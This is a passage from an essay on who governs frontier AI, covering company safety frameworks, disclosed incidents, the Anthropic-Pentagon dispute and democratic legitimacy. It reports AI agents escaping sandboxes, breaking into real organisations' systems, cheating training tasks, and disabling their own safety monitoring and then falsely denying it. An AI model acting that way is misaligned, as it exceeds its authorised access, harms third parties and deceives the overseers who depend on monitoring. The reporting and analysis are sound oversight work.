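Google DeepMind mostly added to its framework in 2025, for example by covering models that could manipulate people's beliefs. It had less to withdraw, because it already described its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry. But when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it took about three weeks to publish a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google had labelled the release experimental and said it was honouring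 those commitments.

No outsider had to approve any of these revisions. In Cambridge in 1977, by contrast, a city committee had to agree before laboratories there could follow looser NIH rules. California now requires large developers to publish and justify major changes to their frameworks, but it doesn't stop them from making the changes.

### Delays that cost something

Companies have sometimes held back even when it was expensive. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised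 tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

This shows that a company's own tests can stop a product it wants to sell. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, so outsiders can't tell how bad a model would have to be to fail, or whether GPT-6.2 passed comfortably.

Anthropic also slowed some of its work in 2026. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month. These environments are practice tasks that reward a model for success. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of them, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new features.

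Anthropic tested whether flawed training environments matter by training a model on 80 of them. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's released models did not behave nearly as badly. The experiment supports the decision to stop and fix the tasks. But Anthropic admitted that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about bad environments as false alarms.

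On 30 November, Amodei announced in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

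Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its competitors haven't stopped. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from a model of AI progress, but it supports Anthropic's earlier argument that one company can't slow the field much by itself. The delay is better evidence of good faith than of effective governance. Anthropic had already removed its promise to pause, so future delays will depend largely on whether its leaders choose them.

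### When AI agents broke into real systems

An AI agent is a model that can take actions on a computer, such as browsing websites or running programs. Companies often test agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from real systems. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

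OpenAI published a technical report and let METR investigate. But Anna August, who audits AI systems, wrote in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) that OpenAI's internal teams had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company knew. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

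Four days later, OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this might be "benign" persistence at a task but that it had no satisfying explanation. This kind of failure is especially worrying because companies rely on monitoring to find other failures.

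Anthropic began to look for similar break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The models were doing hacking exercises against fictional targets. They had been told they had no internet access, but Anthropic and an outside testing company had misunderstood each other and left a connection open.

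In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real. Another model, Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public library of code, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. A newer research model broke into a third organisation but stopped once it worked out that the target was real.

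Anthropic told the three organisations within four days of finding the first signs, although at first it could reach only two, neither of which had noticed the break-in. Those two might never have known if Anthropic hadn't searched its own records.

Anthropic initially put less blame on its models than it did later. On 30 July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By the end of August, after the British government's AI Security Institute had reported another incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic blamed both weak operational security and two alignment problems. It said the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

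The first search had also missed a fourth break-in, from January. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic discovered it in August, in a batch of records it had overlooked, while gathering material for METR. Having to assemble evidence for an independent investigation led the company to the discovery before the investigation had finished.

Meta and Google had similar problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* notes that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, and argues that the industry has poor control over the places where it tests models with their safeguards removed. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

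### Who knew, and when

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model got past the access controls on a website for Australian Medicare statistics and obtained non-public data. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, on 10 September. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI had known for a month before it emailed a general public inbox.

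The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach about two weeks later. He said investigators did not believe the agent had reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reported that he ordered a forensic investigation and expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's Sam Altman. OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have shared its early findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found evidence in emails and texts that the government caused some of the later delay.

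Anthropic's models also caused trouble on government websites. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported that a spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it. Another model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete applications, none of which the State Department processed.

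| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare website | 18 June | About August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Anthropic: first three break-ins | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July (reached two of three) | 30 July |
| Anthropic: police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |
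| Anthropic: visa forms | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

In all four rows, the company found the problem itself. That counts in its favour, but it also means that people outside had no independent way to find out. The Australian government waited 84 days to hear about the Medicare breach, and the Philadelphia police waited 81 days to hear about the false tip. Anthropic took more than two months to notice the tip and then up to two weeks to report it, which is mainly a failure of competence. OpenAI took nearly two months to notice the breach, but then withheld it from the Australian government for another month. It may have sincerely wanted to finish investigating, but the delay left Australian officials unable to check their own systems.

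These are only the incidents that companies have chosen to publish or that reporters have uncovered. According to August, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly had tens of thousands of cases under investigation in late September. A lot of these may be trivial, but nobody outside the companies can tell how many are serious.

### "Not optional"

On 9 October, the leaders of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that incident reporting is "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes their full statement. The officials warned all AI companies that delayed notification would "not be tolerated". They cited national security and the September accord, but did not cite a law or specify a penalty.

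No federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents, according to Fischer and Presta. California's reporting law defines a critical incident so narrowly that no known break-in has clearly qualified. New York and Illinois laws that take effect at the start of 2027 use much the same definition. The main federal law against hacking requires prosecutors to prove that someone intended to enter a computer without permission, which is difficult when no human told the agent to do it.

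Administration officials have said that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But legal experts doubted whether existing law was strong enough, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), and few precedents establish whether a developer or its customer should pay for an agent's damage. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to design a reporting system.

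The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on what companies should record. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the guidance covers agents that take significant actions nobody instructed and get around their operator's controls, even if they harm no one outside the company. It also covers near misses. Reports of these could let one company learn from another's mistakes before repeating them. Anthropic learned from another company's mistakes only after the Hugging Face break-in. But a candid report could also help someone sue or prosecute the company that wrote it.

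By mid-November the task force was offering incentives instead of threats. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary incident reporting. It is unclear how far this applies to AI developers. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, describes the aim as getting banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI.

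The EU's AI Act provides a firmer legal basis, because it requires leading developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But lawyers disagree about whether a break-in that injured nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure counts as serious. The European Commission says cybersecurity breaches do count, but its guidance isn't binding.

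The American government can still use export controls, which Brookings called a "kill switch". Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt recounted how officials imposed them in June 2026, after someone found a way round the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both models. Officials could conceivably threaten to use them against a company that hid an incident, but the task force did not mention export controls in its October statement.

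## What right do engineers have to decide for everyone?

Even if an AI company caught every incident and kept every promise in its safety framework, people outside it could still question its legitimacy and ask why it gets to choose the risks they live with. Political philosophers have long argued about whether knowing more or getting better results can give anyone the right to decide for others.

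### Dahl's argument against guardians

The American political scientist Robert Dahl took up this question in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). Leaving nuclear strategy to experts looked like common sense because the subject was so complicated and a mistake would be so terrible. Dahl called rule by a specially qualified minority "guardianship", an idea that goes back to Plato.

He argued that guardians would need more than technical knowledge. They would also have to judge which goals were worth pursuing and what to give up for them, and care more about the public's interests than their own. Training in physics or strategy provides neither. Even the experts' technical knowledge had a large gap, because no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war.

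Suppose some engineers agree that a new AI model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing 10,000 deaths, and that it will certainly save 20 lives by improving medical care. The expected number of deaths is ten, so releasing the model would save a net ten lives on average. One engineer would release it, while another would refuse to gamble with 10,000 people who had not agreed to the risk. They accept the same numbers, so more engineering knowledge can't settle their disagreement.

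A patient who trusts a doctor can still get a second opinion, refuse treatment or change doctors. This weakens the common reply that we trust doctors and pilots without voting on what they do. Dahl argued that someone who delegates a decision can take it back, whereas people living under guardians have given up control. A democracy can therefore employ any number of experts without letting them rule.

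Dahl acknowledged that most voters did not understand nuclear strategy. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he proposed choosing about 1,000 citizens by lot to study a single issue for perhaps a year, with help from experts, and then announce their recommendations.

### Do good results give someone authority?

Some philosophers think engineers do have a right to decide for everyone. Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, and that we should choose whichever system of government produces the best results. Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), compares voters to a jury. It would be wrong to punish a defendant on the verdict of jurors who ignored the evidence or could not follow it, and he thinks it is similarly wrong to impose the choices of ignorant voters on everyone else.

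This is a serious objection to Dahl, since a fair vote does not help the people killed by a foolish decision. But it is a demanding argument for AI companies to make, because they would have to show that their own rule works better than the realistic alternatives, including one in which engineers advise and officials decide, as happened with British embryo research. Somebody would also have to decide which results count as better. That is easy when one policy kills fewer people and has no drawbacks, but much harder when it saves lives by giving up privacy.

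In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund concedes more to the experts than Dahl does, because he accepts that some people know better than others what a society should do. His response to such a person is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his view, a right to rule needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. He thinks democracy can pass this test because it tends to do better than chance at reaching good decisions without singling anyone out as superior. Critics doubt that any system could satisfy all reasonable people, unless "reasonable" excludes most of those who object.

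Another of Estlund's examples is more helpful to the companies. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders passengers to help the injured. Nobody elected the attendant, but the passengers would be wrong to refuse, and Estlund thinks this gives the orders authority. An AI company might say that it faces a similar emergency and understands it best. But unlike the attendant, who did not cause the crash, AI companies are creating much of the danger they warn about. The attendant's orders are also needed only until rescuers arrive, and legislatures that could take charge of AI already exist.

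### Input and output legitimacy

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy that this argument tends to mix up. Input legitimacy comes from the participation of the people affected (government by the people), and output legitimacy comes from solving their problems well (government for the people). Scharpf developed the distinction in *Governing in Europe* (1999) to explain how the European Union could have some legitimacy even though its citizens had little influence over it.

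Output legitimacy requires good results and some assurance that they will continue. At an independent central bank, unelected experts set interest rates, but a legislature gives the bank its goal and can usually change the law if the bank performs badly. An AI company that sets its own safety limits has almost no input legitimacy. It can build some output legitimacy, but only if outsiders can check its results and correct it.

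### What Anthropic refused

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over who should set limits on military AI. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

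That autumn the Department of War asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

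Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate procurement laws.

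### The arguments on each side

The government's main argument was about accountability. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the president and the American people would decide what the armed forces did, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal, put this more carefully. It accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argued that a company could not become part of military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

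OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar concession about companies like his when he said, "we are not elected". That is a good reason for a company not to overrule an elected government on defence. It applies equally to releasing a powerful model to the public, which nobody elected OpenAI to do either.

The Pentagon also argued that it could not rely on Anthropic. Emil Michael, the official who handled the negotiations, wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to media reports in the court record, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

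Michael's most damaging claim was that Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. With a fixed rule, the military knows in advance what it is buying, but having to call during an operation would give executives a say in that operation, which is much closer to the veto Hegseth described. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage rules.

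Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control. Engineers are well placed to make that claim because it concerns what their product can do. On surveillance, Amodei argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Some legal forms of spying once took too much work to use on a whole population, and AI can make them cheap. He may well be right, but his claim concerns law and privacy, and an AI company has no special authority on either.

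"All lawful uses" is a democratic standard when elected legislators in Congress have considered a practice and allowed it. But a practice can also be lawful because Congress has never considered it, and then its legality is much weaker evidence of what the public would accept.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

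On 27 August, in the California case, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law before her concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found that once the department had deployed a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see how the department was using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She concluded that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them. As evidence, she cited an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a contract.

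The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. The other law covers a risk from "any person", and the majority held that this does not require hostile intent. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the judges took "manipulate" to mean simply arranging or controlling something skilfully. They wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They accepted that the company might have no remote switch, but pointed out that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military will need new versions.

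Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been concerned with deliberate, deceptive subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), she warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

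The two courts could disagree about the designations because the laws use different definitions, but their disagreement over free speech is harder to explain. The D.C. Circuit majority, in an extract published in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department kept giving it work. The department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. This is a good explanation of why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but a weaker one of why Hegseth told contractors to cut all ties with the company.

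On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Only one of the two designations stands unless a court changes that. Neither court had to decide who should set the limits on military AI.

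### Declining to sell and governing others

Declining to sell something is a company's decision about its own work. A company governs other people when it makes a choice for them that they can't avoid. Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, also said the department was free to choose its supplier. Hegseth's order went further by restricting whom thousands of private companies could trade with.

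By the same reasoning, AI companies govern other people most when they release a model. Someone whose hospital is attacked with the help of an AI model may never have used one, and had no chance to decline the risk.

Refusing differs from governing only when there are other suppliers. In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argued that the leading models performed about equally well, and that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of models with public weights. If one company's model were far better than any other, or if all the leading companies refused together, their refusal could work as a veto. Anthropic may have come closer to that position in April, when it announced its Mythos model. The National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos while the government was still defending the designation in court.

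A supplier's power also grows once a customer depends on it. The Pentagon gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which suggests that switching took some effort. Notice periods and a duty to help with the transition can limit this power without taking away the supplier's right to leave.

### Should Congress decide?

Sanders, a data scientist, and Schneier, a security expert, thought both sides were entitled to bargain and that neither was acting for the public. They regarded Amodei's stance as admirable but mostly "posturing" that would help Anthropic's brand. They argued that if Americans find mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, Congress should restrict what the military does, and should also strengthen legal protections for companies that sell to the government.

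Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with some corporate funding, reached much the same conclusion. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) warned that if officials can remove a safeguard by pressuring a contractor, everyone will treat safeguards as negotiable. OpenAI's quick agreement supports this. A law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, which one company's refusal could not do.

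Congress has started to act. In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the senators' efforts but thought they left important gaps in the protection of civilians. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, and the Senate's had got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

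The drawback of leaving the matter to Congress is that the military can adopt AI faster than legislators can agree on limits. A company's refusal is a poor substitute for a law, but it can draw attention to the lack of one, as Anthropic's did.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Surveys suggest that most Americans don't want to leave AI to the companies. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and nine per cent chose speed.

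In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults, 58% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more concerned that it would go too far. But 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

Gallup's question is more informative because it includes a drawback, slower AI development, although Gallup didn't specify how much slower. Neither poll shows which rules people would support, and both predate the Pentagon dispute and the break-ins of 2026. The results weaken any claim that the public has quietly agreed to let companies decide, but they aren't a public decision, because people answering a survey haven't heard the arguments and their answers have no consequences.

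### How companies have consulted the public

AI companies have tried to gather more considered opinions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The resulting list overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's list and found it about as capable as a model trained on the company's rules, and less biased about social groups. The company kept its own rules for its products, but in 2024 added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

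OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways of involving the public. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their answers with its published rules, and changed some of the rules. Meta worked with Stanford University in 2023 to bring together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave.

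These exercises gave the public some influence but no power, because the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. They asked participants how a chatbot should talk, but did not let them decide whether to build a more capable model or how much risk was acceptable. The residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had more power because the city council turned its advice into law. Even ICANN briefly let internet users elect some of its directors. A company could give the public more power by letting an outside body choose the participants and the question, and by promising beforehand to follow the answer.

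### When the government is unaccountable too

The argument for leaving decisions to governments depends on the public being able to control those governments. The public can't do this in a dictatorship, and officials in a democracy can evade control by acting in secret or ignoring the law. Dahl thought this had already happened with American nuclear weapons, which a few officials and advisers controlled with little public scrutiny. An elected president appointed Hegseth and the Senate confirmed him, but giving a contractor a three-day ultimatum is not a very democratic way to make a decision.

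An unaccountable government loses much of its claim to obedience, but engineers do not gain the authority it loses. Estlund's question applies to them as much as to a dictator. Their employers answer mainly to investors, and a company that decides when a government has become illegitimate will sometimes be wrong or swayed by its business interests.

Engineers and companies can still refuse to take part in something they believe is wrong. They don't need a right to rule to do so, any more than a doctor needs one to refuse to help with torture. Refusal is easiest to defend when it is open, because courts, legislators and voters can then judge the reasons. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor. They could file it because Anthropic had refused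 in public.

Secret resistance is much harder to justify. A company that trained a model to fail in operations the company disliked would be making military decisions itself, and nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. Such sabotage might still be right under a murderous regime, as it sometimes was for factory workers in occupied Europe. But in a country where courts still rule against the government, a company has better options, including going to court.

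## How far do the old cases apply to AI?

The old cases are a useful guide to AI only if AI resembles them in ways that affected how they turned out. Five features mattered: who paid for the work, how many people had to agree to a limit, how fast the technology changed, whether anyone could contain or reverse the harm, and whether the government had its own experts. No case matches AI on all five.

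### Who pays

In *Nature* in 2008, Paul Berg asked whether another meeting like Asilomar could settle newer scientific disputes. He pointed out that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions, so they could meet and say what they thought. He added that economic self-interest complicated many other issues in science. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*, which summarises his essay, applies the point to AI, whose researchers mostly work for private companies.

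The contrast is slightly overstated. Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder* that companies sent representatives to Asilomar. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) reports that an early experiment with animal genes both alarmed scientists and encouraged entrepreneurs. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976. But in 1975 hardly anyone had a product or investors to protect.

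Public money also gave officials a way to enforce rules. The NIH could withdraw a biologist's grant, and ARPA could disconnect a contractor that refused to adopt TCP/IP. Governments pay for little of the work on the leading AI models, so they can't control it that way. This makes Asilomar and the early internet weaker precedents for trusting AI companies. In this respect AI is most like the chemical industry of the 1980s, whose voluntary programme did not speed up its members' progress on emissions.

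Private funding also affects who learns enough to criticise AI companies. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte worries rising computing costs will confine advanced AI research to large companies working "behind closed doors". In June 2026 a House committee voted 29–0 for his bill to give academics a permanent shared supply of computing power and data.

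### How many must agree

Only six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026. Aircraft manufacturing is a close match for AI because a few large firms lead both industries and watch one another closely, as Boeing did with Airbus.

But competitors can match an AI model's abilities within months, which nobody can do with an airliner. The British government's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had roughly the same hacking ability as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. An agreement among the leading companies might therefore hold back a dangerous capability for only half a year unless the companies trailing them also joined. Berg's moratorium faced less of this pressure because few laboratories could do the experiments at the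 time.

Bhardwaj's opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* describes AI companies as hostages of one another and recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint. Joseph Rees described nuclear utilities the same way. Their fear of one another's accidents gave them a reason to help weak competitors improve, and AI companies may share that fear. But Bhardwaj also says that when one AI company moves ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow, which gives them a reason to cut corners. Utilities rarely faced that pressure, so the success of INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, is only limited evidence that AI companies could regulate themselves successfully.

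### How fast it changes

AI's pace is most like that of reactors in the 1960s, when American manufacturers sold plants four or five times larger than any they had experience running. AI companies also release new models before anyone has much experience with the previous ones. But reactors took years to build, which gave critics time to force public hearings on the emergency cooling systems, whereas a new AI model can reach millions of people within days.

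This makes detailed legislation less useful. Britain took six years to turn the Warnock committee's report into law, and the delay did little harm because embryologists did not approach the 14-day limit until 2016. An AI law that took six years might regulate models that were no longer in use.

But governments can do some things much faster than pass laws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. The AI Security Institute had access to the model and published its findings six days later, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). So the pace of AI is a better argument for giving officials early access and standing powers than for leaving decisions to the companies, whose own engineers also have less time to find faults.

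### Whether harm can be contained or reversed

How far the old cases apply depends on how a company releases its model. If the model runs only on computers the company controls, the company can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, much as a regulator can ground an aircraft. A model whose weights anyone can download is more like an organism released from a laboratory. It may be even harder to contain, because weakened bacteria tend to die out, while a file can be copied perfectly for ever.

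Internet engineers have done best with mistakes that were easy to reverse, such as the Internet Architecture Board's 1992 plan or the false route to YouTube. Quick correction helps much less when the harm is permanent. Switching off an AI model does not return stolen data or cure people infected by a pathogen it helped to design. AI companies therefore have a weaker claim than the internet's engineers to release first and repair later, especially when they publish a model's weights.

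### Whether the government has its own experts

Britain has gone furthest in building public expertise. The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many from leading AI companies. The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. One of its teams took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

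The American centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Roll Call reported that Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year. He called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. Money affects what the testers can find. In July the British institute warned that lower-budget tests may understate what a model can do (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

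The American centre has also had trouble keeping leaders. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The centre then stopped publishing its research, and by November its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Critics fear political appointees could suppress unwelcome findings, while supporters think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money. The Atomic Energy Commission's record gives the critics good reason to worry.

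On expertise, AI most resembles aviation at the time of the 737 MAX, when the Federal Aviation Administration employed capable people who depended on Boeing for information. The British institute says it has "privileged access" to how companies develop their models, but The New York Times reported that its researchers are not told how the top models are trained. The FAA can also ground aircraft, while the institute has no equivalent power over AI models. Pay is another obstacle, because staff below the senior leaders can earn no more than £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions.

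Britain has clearly narrowed the gap in testing finished models, while the American effort looks fragile. Neither has closed the gap in knowledge of how companies build these models.

### What the nuclear analogy is good for

Writers on AI governance compare AI with nuclear technology particularly often. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from this comparison. The works covered four subjects: the early development of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international agreements, and domestic safety rules.

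Hatz found that these works use the analogy in three main ways. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence. One proposal adapts mutually assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each state could sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. Others look for mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead, and a plan that locks in one country's advantage in AI may fail for the same reason. The third use is to make ambitious proposals seem less eccentric, since governments once seriously discussed giving up control of the bomb.

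The nuclear case is less useful as a model for AI institutions. Inspectors can count and weigh uranium, but AI is software that changes quickly and is easy to hide. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. And there has been no event like Hiroshima to make countries agree on the danger. Many of the works consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most stress its limits. Some argue for controlling advanced chips instead, since these are physical and come from few suppliers. But chips are harder to detect than uranium, and controlling them does little once someone has published a model's weights.

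Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite such differences, since learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is right, but the review can't show how often the analogy misleads people. It included only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history and ended with recommendations, so they were all written by people who already thought the comparison worthwhile.

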